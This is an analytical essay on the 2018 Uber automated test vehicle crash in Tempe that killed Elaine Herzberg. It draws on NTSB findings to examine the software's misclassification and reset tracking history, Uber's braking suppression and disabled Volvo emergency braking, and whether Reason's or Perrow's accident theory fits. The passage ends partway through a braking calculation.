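# The 2018 Uber test vehicle death in Tempe: latent conditions or system accident?

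## The crash and the two theories of accidents applied to it

On the night of March 18, 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. For about five of the last six seconds before the crash, the employee was looking down toward where she had put her phone.

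The simplest explanation of the death is that the supervisor failed to supervise. Two other explanations draw on general theories of accidents, one by the psychologist James Reason and one by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Both theories attribute accidents to problems beyond the conduct of the person at the wheel, but they differ on what kind of problems these are and whether anyone could have foreseen them.

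### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, finished its inquiry twenty months after the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of that night. The report does not name the pedestrian, but KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in San Diego, gave her name and age in its coverage of the findings.

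North Mill Avenue has two northbound through lanes near the crash site, where the roadway widens to 51 feet as two left-turn lanes begin to form. The speed limit is 45 mph. A landscaped median about 71 feet wide separates the two directions of traffic. In 2018 the median had an X-shaped strip of red brick that looked like a footpath, and four signs that prohibited crossing and directed pedestrians to a crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet north, at Curry Road, and there was none for 2,700 feet to the south. After the crash, the city replaced the brick with rocks that are hard to walk on. NTSB investigators could not determine how Herzberg had reached the median. Shortly before 10 p.m. she left it and walked east across the northbound lanes with the bicycle at her left side. The road was dry and the street lights were on. She appears on video in a dark coat, and the bicycle had no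 reflectors facing the oncoming car.

Uber had fitted the car, a 2017 Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle, with its own computers, cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was traveling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its sensors first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian, never correctly predicted her path and, the NTSB found, did not slow the car in response to her. The car was slowing slightly anyway because its route turned right at Curry Road.

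The operator looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator was unhurt.

### The company and its test program

Uber, founded in 2009 as a ride-sharing company, set up its Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) in 2015 to develop an automated vehicle. The division was based in Pittsburgh and had more than 1,000 employees at five locations. Its Tempe center housed 40 of the modified Volvos and employed 254 vehicle operators under 16 supervisors. The center tested Uber's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, and collected data to improve it. Uber ATG had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so the trip on March 18 was only for testing. By then the fleet had driven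 the same loop about 50,000 times.

A vehicle operator's job was to watch the road and the ADS and to take over in an emergency. When the operator in the Tempe crash began her training, Uber ATG put two people in each car, one to monitor the road from the driver's seat and one to log events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed it to run more cars.

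The software was known to be unfinished. The NTSB observed that developers of any new technology expect errors and failures during development, and that automated driving differs chiefly because part of its development takes place among other road users. The agency therefore concluded that the danger from an immature system depends on the protections around it. This matters for both theories of the crash, because a software mistake cannot by itself count as a surprise. Anyone who calls the accident unforeseeable has to show that something else about it was unexpected.

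### What the NTSB found

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate transportation accidents, determine their probable causes and recommend ways to prevent others. The NTSB does not assign fault. Federal regulations define its investigations as fact-finding proceedings without adverse parties, and federal law bars litigants from using its accident reports in civil suits for damages. "Probable cause" is therefore a term of safety investigation, and naming a person's conduct as a probable cause does not establish legal liability. Uber ATG, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation took part in the Tempe investigation as parties, although the NTSB ultimately criticized two of the three.

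On November 19, 2019, the board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal cell phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip.

The board then named three failings at Uber ATG that contributed to the crash: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with operators' automation complacency. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly when it seldom fails. The board attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values, attitudes and practices that determine how an organization manages safety.

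The last two factors in the statement were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment.

People who hold the operator responsible and people who hold the company responsible can both quote this statement. The first group can cite the probable cause, along with the NTSB's separate finding that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The second group can answer that the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber ATG's safety culture had created conditions that contributed specifically to the operator's distraction on that trip. On this reading, the company's failings helped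 produce the probable cause as well as contributing to the crash in other ways. The recommendations also support this reading, since none of the six concerns the operator's own conduct. Two are addressed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (the federal regulator of vehicle safety), two to Arizona, one to the national association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber ATG.

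The statement does not weight the factors it lists. The operator's lapse was the human failure closest in time to the impact, so it may be listed first as much because of its timing as its importance.

Some evidence supports a third reading, in which the trouble lay in how decisions affected one another. The NTSB found that removing the second operator had worsened the effects of weak oversight, and that Uber ATG had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking without giving its own system the same abilities. But Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, declined in a concurring statement to call the event an accident, and wrote that the sequence was "predictable except for the exact time and place." Although Landsberg knew the whole sequence when he wrote this, which makes prediction look easier than it was, anyone who calls the result unforeseeable still has to answer his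 claim.

### Reason: active failures and latent conditions

James Reason set out his account of accidents in 1990, in a book and a Royal Society paper. The paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), divided the human contribution to disasters into two kinds. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, train drivers and control room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions made well before anyone could have recognized an accident in progress. Their damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and get through the system's defenses. They come mostly from people far from the scene, such as designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

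Reason later preferred the term latent conditions, which carries less blame. Designers, builders, procedure writers and top managers create these conditions through their decisions. Reason (2000) wrote in *Human error* that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be." He compared latent conditions to pathogens resident in the human body, which do no harm until stress or an outside agent sets off a disease.

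The 1990 paper also contains an early version of the drawing Reason became known for. It shows the elements of a productive organization as planes, one behind another: decision makers, line managers, the preconditions for work (equipment and a skilled, alert workforce), the work itself, and the defenses against foreseeable harm. In later versions the planes became slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice representing a defense and its holes representing weaknesses. A hazard that gets through one slice is usually stopped by another behind it. An accident requires holes in every slice to line up, opening what Reason called a "trajectory of opportunity," so each of the weaknesses involved is necessary for the accident but not sufficient to cause it alone.

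One of Reason's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The active failure was that the crew left harbor with the bow doors open. The latent conditions were an overworked and undermanned crew, strong pressure from management to keep to a tight schedule, and docking facilities that did not suit the ship. That day, those facilities and an unusually high tide left the ship trimmed nose-down. A latent condition can also grow until it produces what Reason, in a 1997 book, called an organizational accident, one whose causes lie largely in decisions and conditions across an organization.

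The 1990 paper bases its claim that front-line errors are a small part of the problem on an analysis of 180 event reports from the nuclear power industry. The analysts identified 387 root causes, of which operators initiated only about 8 percent. That is suggestive for nuclear plants, which have many engineered defenses, but it applies less surely to a car with one person in it. Reason himself called the pathogen metaphor far from a workable theory and its terms unacceptably vague. He said it would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident had shown them where to look. Every application of the theory to Tempe faces this difficulty, because almost any past decision at Uber ATG can be made to look like a latent failure once investigators know how the crash happened. The useful evidence is therefore whatever people could have noticed before March 18.

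### Perrow: complexity, coupling and the system accident

Perrow's theory came out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that adding warnings and safeguards cannot make certain systems safe, because these make the systems more complex and may create new kinds of accident. He sorted systems along two dimensions.

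Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that people find hard to see or understand at the time. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where trouble at one station does not interact with trouble at another in unexpected ways. Tight coupling means that a system has no slack. Events follow one another so quickly, or in such a fixed order, that people have little chance to step in.

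A system can have either property without the other. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, uses a university and a dam as examples. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts interact in unexpected ways, but if a teacher falls ill someone else can take the class, and the institution can delay or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When part of it fails, the rest may follow and nobody can stop it, but it is clear what is happening.

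Perrow held that systems with both properties will eventually have a system accident, or normal accident. Two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that designers and trainers had not anticipated. The interaction defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they can work out what is happening. Such accidents are rare, but Perrow called them "normal" because they are built into the system. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, any one of which the staff could easily have handled on its own.

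Perrow contrasted this with the component failure accident, which is preventable and far more common. Several things may go wrong in this type too, but they follow a sequence that could be anticipated. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, distinguishes the two types by whether the system's designers had anticipated the interaction, so the number of failures does not determine the type.

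Perrow applied the label "system accident" sparingly. In the purest case, he wrote, no one has done anything seriously wrong. Reason counted Bhopal, Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger* among the disasters that show latent failures at work. Perrow said that none of the three was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

### The question for Tempe

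The two theories overlap. Reason cited Perrow and expected complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems to contain more latent failures than simple ones. Both men distrusted investigations that end with the last person to touch the controls, and would want to know why stopping the car depended entirely on a distracted operator.

The two theories differ on the rest of the explanation. Several circumstances had to coincide on North Mill Avenue: software that could not correctly identify a person walking a bicycle across the road, a design that left emergency braking to the operator, a factory safety system that was switched off, and a lone operator whom supervisors seldom checked. A follower of Reason sees these as separate weaknesses, each traceable to a decision made months or years earlier, that happened to combine that night. A follower of Perrow asks whether perception, software and human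 monitoring interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, so that examining each part alone would not have revealed the danger.

Which theory fits the crash affects what a company in Uber ATG's position should do. Reason's remedy is to find and correct latent conditions before something triggers an accident, which assumes that a competent organization can find enough of them. Perrow was much less hopeful about the most dangerous systems. He thought some should be redesigned to be simpler and more loosely coupled, and others sharply cut back or abandoned.

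Both theories allow for several failures at once, so a longer list of what went wrong in Tempe will not show which one fits better. Evidence of what people at Uber ATG expected before the crash might help. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, so somebody there had plainly foreseen a person in the road, even though its software had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. It is harder to establish whether anybody had worked out how the software, the brakes and a bored operator would interact when a pedestrian appeared.

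## How the driving software tracked the pedestrian and misjudged her path

The car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, although people often explain the Tempe crash by saying that the car did not see her. In May 2018, Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that radar and lidar had detected her about six seconds before impact. The software misinterpreted the sensor data. It labeled her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact.

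The software detected the pedestrian early enough to prevent the crash. From braking tests at the site, the NTSB calculated that the Volvo needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph under maximum braking. Full braking that began 3.5 seconds after the first detection would still have stopped the car short of her. Based on the car's speed and distance from her, steady braking from the moment of detection would have required only about a fifth of its maximum braking force.

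The car's radar and lidar did not depend on street lamps, because they send out their own radio waves and laser light. Video from the car's forward-facing cameras may help to explain why the claim persists that Herzberg came out of the dark too late for anything to react. She becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision, her shoes first and then the wheel rims of the bicycle. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the video suggests.

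### From sensor readings to a planned path

The ADS used a map that Uber ATG employees had made by driving each test route manually while the sensors recorded lane markings, curbs, traffic signals, signs and buildings. The mapped route served as the car's initial motion plan, which set where it would go and how fast. While driving, the ADS had to detect objects that were not on the map and determine whether any of them would get in the car's way.

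The driving software tracked objects using three kinds of sensors. A lidar unit on the roof scanned in all directions to more than 100 meters (328 feet). Eight radars alternated between a narrow scan reaching up to 180 meters (591 feet) and a wider one reaching 65 meters. Eleven cameras covered the full circle around the car, and their range depended on an object's size and visibility.

Once the sensors had detected an object, the ADS processed it in five steps:

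1. It tracked the object, recording its position over time and calculating its heading and speed. The earlier positions made up the object's tracking history.
2. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other," which meant unknown. It combined data from all three kinds of sensors to do this, giving some sensors priority over others and favoring recent observations.
3. It assigned the object a goal, according to what objects of that class usually do in that place. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, generally received the goal of driving along the lane with the traffic.
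4. It predicted several possible paths from the goal and the tracking history, and updated them with each new position.
5. If a predicted path crossed the car's own path, it changed the motion plan, gradually where it could and abruptly in an emergency.

In this arrangement, if the software misclassifies an object, it also assigns the object the wrong goal and predicts the wrong path. The car then keeps its speed because the software finds nothing heading toward the car. This can happen without any part failing. The ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (May 2018) also recorded no faults or diagnostic messages.

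### What the ADS recorded

Uber ATG gave the NTSB the trip data and a playback of the sensor measurements. Investigators used both to build a timeline, which the table below condenses.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Vehicle action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Continues on route |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Continues on route |
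| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Continues on route |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car | Continues on route |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left through lane | Continues; at 3.6 seconds, plans to slow for the right turn |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Continues on route |
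| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car | Continues on route |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around the object, to its right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; emergency recognized; braking suppressed for one second |

At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb, where the two left-turn lanes begin. Radar detected her, and the ADS estimated her speed and classified her as a vehicle.

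Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. By then the car was roughly 325 feet from her. The NTSB put the lidar's maximum range at about that distance or more, so the lidar does not seem to have been slow. But the ADS classified what the lidar detected as "other" and treated it as a new object. The ADS had no earlier positions for the object and could not determine its speed, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

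At 4.2 seconds the ADS reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, and again it had no tracking history and predicted no movement. It kept that label for the next 0.3 seconds, long enough to use some tracking history and a goal. It then predicted that the vehicle would travel up the left through lane, next to the test car's lane. Herzberg had just entered the left through lane on foot and was crossing it.

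For the next second or so, the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". The ADS predicted that the object would stay still each time the label changed and would move along the left lane whenever a label lasted, and neither prediction put her in the car's path.

The ADS reclassified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, which was partly right, since she was pushing one. But it assigned her the goal of moving with the traffic, as a bicycle in a travel lane usually does, so its prediction at 2.5 seconds was the same as it had been for a vehicle.

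At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS changed Herzberg's label back to "other", and her position overlapped the car's lane for the first time. The ADS planned to pass her on the right. That would have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking from the car's left to its right, so the plan would have steered the car the same way she was walking. One more step by her was enough to make the plan fail, and it failed 0.3 seconds later.

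At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS again classified her as a bicycle, this time in the car's own lane, and recognized an emergency. It still misjudged her path, predicting that the bicycle would travel ahead of the car in the same lane. According to the NTSB, the system recognized the danger only when it determined that she was already in the car's path. The ADS then began action suppression, a one-second delay during which it withheld braking.

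The NTSB described the sequence slightly differently in its preliminary report. There it wrote that the software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle and then a bicycle, and recognized an emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. Fortune and others repeated that version. The NTSB analyzed the sequence more fully in its final report, and that timeline replaces the earlier one.

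### The design rules behind the wrong predictions

Classifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, as the NTSB acknowledged, and a person walking beside a bicycle is a hard case. A misclassification need not have led to a collision, but three design rules made the system mispredict Herzberg's path when its classification of her kept changing.

The most damaging rule was that when the ADS changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. This did not affect a car that kept the label "vehicle" from first detection, but an object that was hard to identify lost its history repeatedly, even though its movement was the most important to measure.

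Another rule covered objects labeled "other." The ADS assigned them no goal because it had no basis for predicting where an unidentified object was headed. It assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. This is sensible for a box at the roadside, but the ADS applied the same rule to moving objects it could not identify.

The software could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum's November 2019 news article *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* went further, reporting that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

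The NTSB's final report is not entirely consistent about whether the software could recognize a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. In one passage, investigators wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk," which supports the magazine's version. In their analysis, however, they wrote that the ADS could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. They also described how the ADS might still predict a path across the road for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, based on observed speed and direction, if it continually classified the person as a pedestrian. This would have required the software to be able to use that label there. The better reading is that the ADS could recognize such pedestrians but its design restricted what it predicted for them.

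On this reading, the missing goal had no direct effect on any prediction in the timeline, because the ADS never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. But if it had briefly done so, it would have had neither a history nor a crossing goal from which to predict that she would keep walking. If location did influence the label, as the first passage implies, the omission mattered much more.

The rules were harmful in combination. If the ADS had kept her tracking history, frequently changing her label would have mattered much less, because her earlier positions showed steady movement toward the car's lane. It could also have predicted the crossing from her speed, even without assigning her a crossing goal, if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian.

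The lost history does not fully explain the mistaken predictions. The ADS labeled Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and recorded no further change until 1.5 seconds before impact. By then it should have built up about a second of new history, during which she would have walked about five feet sideways, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The most likely explanation is that the goal assigned to a bicycle outweighed her measured movement. This is an inference from the timeline, and the NTSB cautioned that path prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those listed in the timeline. If the inference is right, keeping the history when the label changed would have improved the predictions but might not have corrected them.

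In *Fast or Accurate?*, a law article on the trade-off between speed and accuracy in autonomous vehicles, Cooper and Levy (2022) wrote that the car's sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was ahead, and that the car had already hit her by the time the sensors agreed there was one. This does not match the NTSB's timeline. Radar and lidar data did produce different labels at the start, but every label from 5.2 seconds before impact onward came from lidar, and none of them was "pedestrian." The ADS made a definite prediction at almost every step rather than waiting for a conflict to be settled, and those predictions did not indicate that the car needed to slow down.

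Cooper and Levy's practical suggestion does not depend on that account. They argued that slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe, since there were no other cars on the road. If an object's label changes several times in three seconds, the software has failed to identify it, and a designer could program the car to slow down in response. In Tempe, the label changes did not cause the car to slow down.

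### How a reset hides sideways movement

A small example shows why losing the history matters so much. It uses round numbers and is simpler than Uber ATG's software.

Suppose a person walks straight across the left of two lanes at 5 feet per second, toward the lane where a car is approaching. The left lane is 13.6 feet wide, as on North Mill Avenue. Herzberg seems to have walked a little faster. According to the NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact. The widths of the road and its lanes put the edge of that lane about 20 feet from the curb, so she covered roughly 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second.

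Suppose also that the software measures the person's position every half second. To estimate sideways speed it needs at least two positions:

sideways speed = change in sideways position ÷ time between measurements

In half a second, the person moves from 13.6 feet to 11.1 feet away from the car's lane, a speed of 5 feet per second. At that speed, the person will reach the lane in another 2.2 seconds. A car going 44 mph covers about 140 feet in that time, so with this prediction there is room to brake.

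Suppose the label changes at every measurement and each change discards the earlier positions. The software then only ever has one position, which is not enough to calculate speed. If the new label is "other," the software treats the person as stationary. If the new label is "vehicle" or "bicycle," it can assign the goal of moving along the lane, so it predicts forward movement that isn't happening and still predicts no sideways movement.

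| Seconds since entering the left lane | Distance from the car's lane (feet) | Prediction with history kept | Prediction after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1 | Enters the car's lane in 2.2 seconds | Stays 11.1 feet away |
| 1.0 | 8.6 | Enters in 1.7 seconds | Stays 8.6 feet away |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | Enters in 1.2 seconds | Stays 6.1 feet away |
| 2.0 | 3.6 | Enters in 0.7 seconds | Stays 3.6 feet away |
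| 2.5 | 1.1 | Enters in 0.2 seconds | Stays 1.1 feet away |

Every prediction in the last column is reasonable for an object that has just appeared. From top to bottom, the column shows something moving steadily toward the car, but software that discards the earlier rows cannot compare them. The first prediction that indicates danger comes when the person is already in the car's lane.

The real ADS did not reset at every measurement. When a label lasted, the system had some history to use, but over short intervals that history contained very little sideways movement. Between 2.6 and 2.5 seconds before impact, for instance, Herzberg would have moved only about half a foot toward the car's lane, and a cyclist riding along a lane can drift that far without intending to leave it.

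### Whether Uber ATG could have expected a mid-block crossing

The evidence suggests that people crossed streets away from crosswalks in front of Uber's test cars often enough for the company to know about it. This makes the software's lack of a crossing goal for such pedestrians harder to excuse.

Uber ATG had several ways to learn how its software responded to people in the road. Its cars had made some 50,000 trips around the loop, and the company regularly reviewed segments of video from their cameras during development. Operators could also use a tablet in the car to mark when the ADS reacted wrongly to something it should have been able to handle.

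In the second week of training, operators drove on a closed course toward motorized dummies that stood in for pedestrians. The exercises were designed to teach them to scan for people both on and away from crosswalks.

The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the loop 73 times with the ADS driving. In the factual part of its report, the NTSB wrote that she and other operators "routinely" encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the ADS was driving, but in the analysis it wrote that operators reported "occasionally" encountering pedestrians crossing mid-block. Both words appear to summarize the same interviews, and the report gives no count for either. The difference matters somewhat, because routine encounters would have given Uber ATG far more chances to notice a weakness in path prediction. But even occasional encounters across the whole fleet would have made mid-block crossings a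 known condition of testing.

Some evidence supports the other side, at least for this stretch of road. The ten-year crash history between the highway overpass and Curry Road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. At the NTSB's request, the city counted people there for 24 hours in June 2018 and found 66 pedestrians and 12 bicyclists. The NTSB thought the usual number was smaller because a nearby business had held a musical event that day. The count covered everyone along about 500 feet of road, so it does not show how many crossed. Uber ATG's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the ADS driving, and no test car hit a person in any of them.

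These figures carry less weight because the software's limitation applied wherever the ADS was operating, not only on North Mill Avenue, and the test routes included downtown Tempe. The absence of earlier pedestrian collisions is also weak evidence that the ADS predicted pedestrians' paths correctly. People on foot usually wait for a gap in traffic, and attentive operators can brake, so a crash could have been avoided even when the ADS misjudged someone's path.

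The NTSB concluded that pedestrians crossing mid-block "should be an anticipated safety risk when testing in urban environments," and that Uber ATG had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limitations. The evidence supports that conclusion about the crossing itself. It is less clear whether anyone had foreseen that the software would repeatedly change its label for a person pushing a bicycle and discard her earlier movement each time. Each of the rules involved was deliberate, so an engineer could have predicted this failure by considering them together. Whether anyone did so before March 18 bears on the argument that the crash was a system accident.

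### The later software and Uber's simulation

Uber ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with revised software. Two of the revisions changed how the ADS predicted paths. It could now assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and used them along with the current classification to predict the object's path. The NTSB did not list a separate change to the treatment of "other" objects, but keeping the earlier positions should have helped with these as well, since the ADS could then measure how an unidentified object had been moving.

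These changes show that Uber ATG could build a system without the old rules, but not when the company recognized the need for one. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report for the investigation, notes that Uber ATG had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, but does not separate them from the changes that the crash prompted. If the revisions to path prediction were among the earlier plans, the company already knew about the limitation while its cars were on the road in Tempe.

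At the NTSB's request, Uber ATG also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its revised software. The company reported that the new software detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian when she was about 88 meters (290 feet) away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and it would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. According to the final report, this would have prevented the crash.

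The result is plausible because it is based on data from the car's own sensors, and the reported distance and time match the car's recorded speed. It suggests the sensors had gathered enough information to identify a pedestrian more than four seconds ahead, which is further reason to attribute the failure to the software.

The simulation is much weaker evidence of how safe the revised system was. Uber ATG ran it and reported the outcome, and the company had an interest in showing that it had fixed the problem. By September its engineers had also known for six months which event the software needed to handle, so they could have tuned it to that event, even without meaning to. Success on a case known in advance is little evidence that the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. In a stronger test, someone outside the company would have chosen many crossings that the developers had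 not seen and checked the results.

The simulation also cannot show which revision made the difference. The NTSB noted that the September version contained changes beyond those it described. The new software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the old software never did, so better classification may have contributed as much as the retained history or the new crossing goal.

A replay of one crash also doesn't show how often the new software would predict crossings that never happen. A system that predicts people may step into the road anywhere could brake for many who are only standing at the curb, and unnecessary hard braking has its own dangers. Uber ATG told investigators that false alarms had not increased after its changes, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had tested the Tempe cars at up to 45 mph, and at higher speeds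 the software has less time to distinguish a real hazard from a false one.

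## Why no emergency brake was applied

The car that struck Elaine Herzberg had two systems that could brake hard without a human. Uber's ADS detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, after its classification errors had used up most of the available time. It then withheld hard braking, as Uber ATG had designed it to. Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision is imminent, but Uber ATG had set up its test cars so that AEB was off whenever the ADS was driving.

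Uber ATG restricted emergency braking in its own software because it feared false alarms, and it turned off Volvo's system because the two sets of equipment could interfere with each other. Accounts of the crash often merge these into a single decision to turn off emergency braking. Some of the confusion goes back to the NTSB's preliminary report, which described the disabled Volvo functions and, a few paragraphs later, gave Uber's explanation that "emergency braking maneuvers are not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behavior. A footnote shows that this explanation concerned Uber's own software, but Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, applied it to Volvo's system.

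### The limits on the ADS's braking

Uber ATG set two limits on how the ADS could brake. The first was a maximum deceleration of 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake harder than that, averaging 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that stretch of road.

The other limit was on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. The ADS could increase its deceleration by no more than 5 m/s² each second (5 m/s³), so it needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its maximum of 7 m/s².

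The ADS treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit. The NTSB's examples were a vehicle ahead braking suddenly and a hidden pedestrian darting into the road. The ADS then began action suppression, holding back its braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, or the operator took over. Nothing alerted the operator when this delay began.

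If the operator had not taken over and the hazard remained, the ADS braked as hard as the two limits allowed, provided that this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake at its maximum just to make a collision less severe.

The definition of an emergency and the later test used the same limits. An emergency was defined as a situation that braking within those limits could not resolve, and a second later the car would be closer to the hazard and would need to brake even harder. The ADS could therefore pass the later test only if something had changed, for example if a pedestrian had stepped back or the car ahead had sped up. If the hazard stayed in the car's path, the rules always led to an alert and a gentle slowdown. This is an inference from the rules as the NTSB described them, but an engineer could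 have drawn it before the crash without knowing the software's code.

The limits also made emergencies more common. From 44 mph, the car needed about 134 feet to stop without exceeding either limit, compared with about 70 feet under full braking. At that speed, an obstacle that the car could avoid only by stopping created an emergency if the ADS first recognized it less than about two seconds away.

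### Why Uber ATG held the brakes back

Uber ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms. The software was still in development and might detect a hazard where none existed, causing the car to make an unnecessary extreme maneuver. Hard braking can itself cause a crash if another driver is following closely. Uber ATG's records give this concern some support. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the ADS driving, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. However, the NTSB did not report how many of those followed sudden braking, and drivers also rear-end cars that are braking normally.

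Press reports had described a similar trade-off before the NTSB published anything. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash*, relayed a report in The Information that Uber executives thought the software too readily dismissed objects in the car's path. The NTSB's timeline gives a different mechanism. The ADS mostly predicted that Herzberg would not be in the car's path, and once it detected the danger, its emergency rules kept it from braking hard.

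The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a maneuver may be technically reasonable in a system expected to make errors. It objected to combining suppression with the rule against braking to soften a crash, and concluded that the rule had increased the risks of testing on public roads. The objection is strong because the possibility of a false alarm justifies a pause for checking, but not withholding hard braking afterward. When the hazard was still there after the one-second pause, a false alarm was less likely than before, yet the ADS still did not brake hard.

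### The last 1.2 seconds

Action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43.2 mph about 73 feet (22.3 meters) from the point where it would hit Herzberg. The NTSB did not state that distance, which is calculated from the recorded speeds. To stop within it, the car needed to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s². This was more than the ADS could use but less than the car could achieve, so the collision was unavoidable within the software's limits, though perhaps not within the car's.

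For the next second the ADS did not brake in response to Herzberg. The car lost 2.7 mph because it was already slowing for the right turn at Curry Road.

Suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car at 40.5 mph and about 12 feet away. Herzberg was still in its path, and the operator, whom Uber ATG relied on as the main safeguard in an emergency, had not taken over. The ADS sounded its alert and generated a plan for a gradual slowdown. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether that slowdown started before the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Any such slowdown made little difference, since the car had lost only about 1.5 mph by then from all causes.

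The NTSB's preliminary report put the threshold for an emergency maneuver at 6.5 m/s² and stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrects both points. The ADS did have an alert, but it came too late to help.

An alert at the start of suppression would have been better design, but it would probably not have saved Herzberg. The operator looked up about one second before impact, and the NTSB found that by then she could not have avoided the collision. Suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alert at that point would have given her only about 0.2 seconds more.

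### What harder braking could have achieved

Simple physics gives a rough idea of what each restriction cost. The calculations below are idealized. They assume a constant braking force once the brakes are fully on, and no delay between the software's command and the brakes' response. For constant braking, the speed at which the car reaches Herzberg follows from:

(speed at impact)² = (starting speed)² − 2 × deceleration × distance

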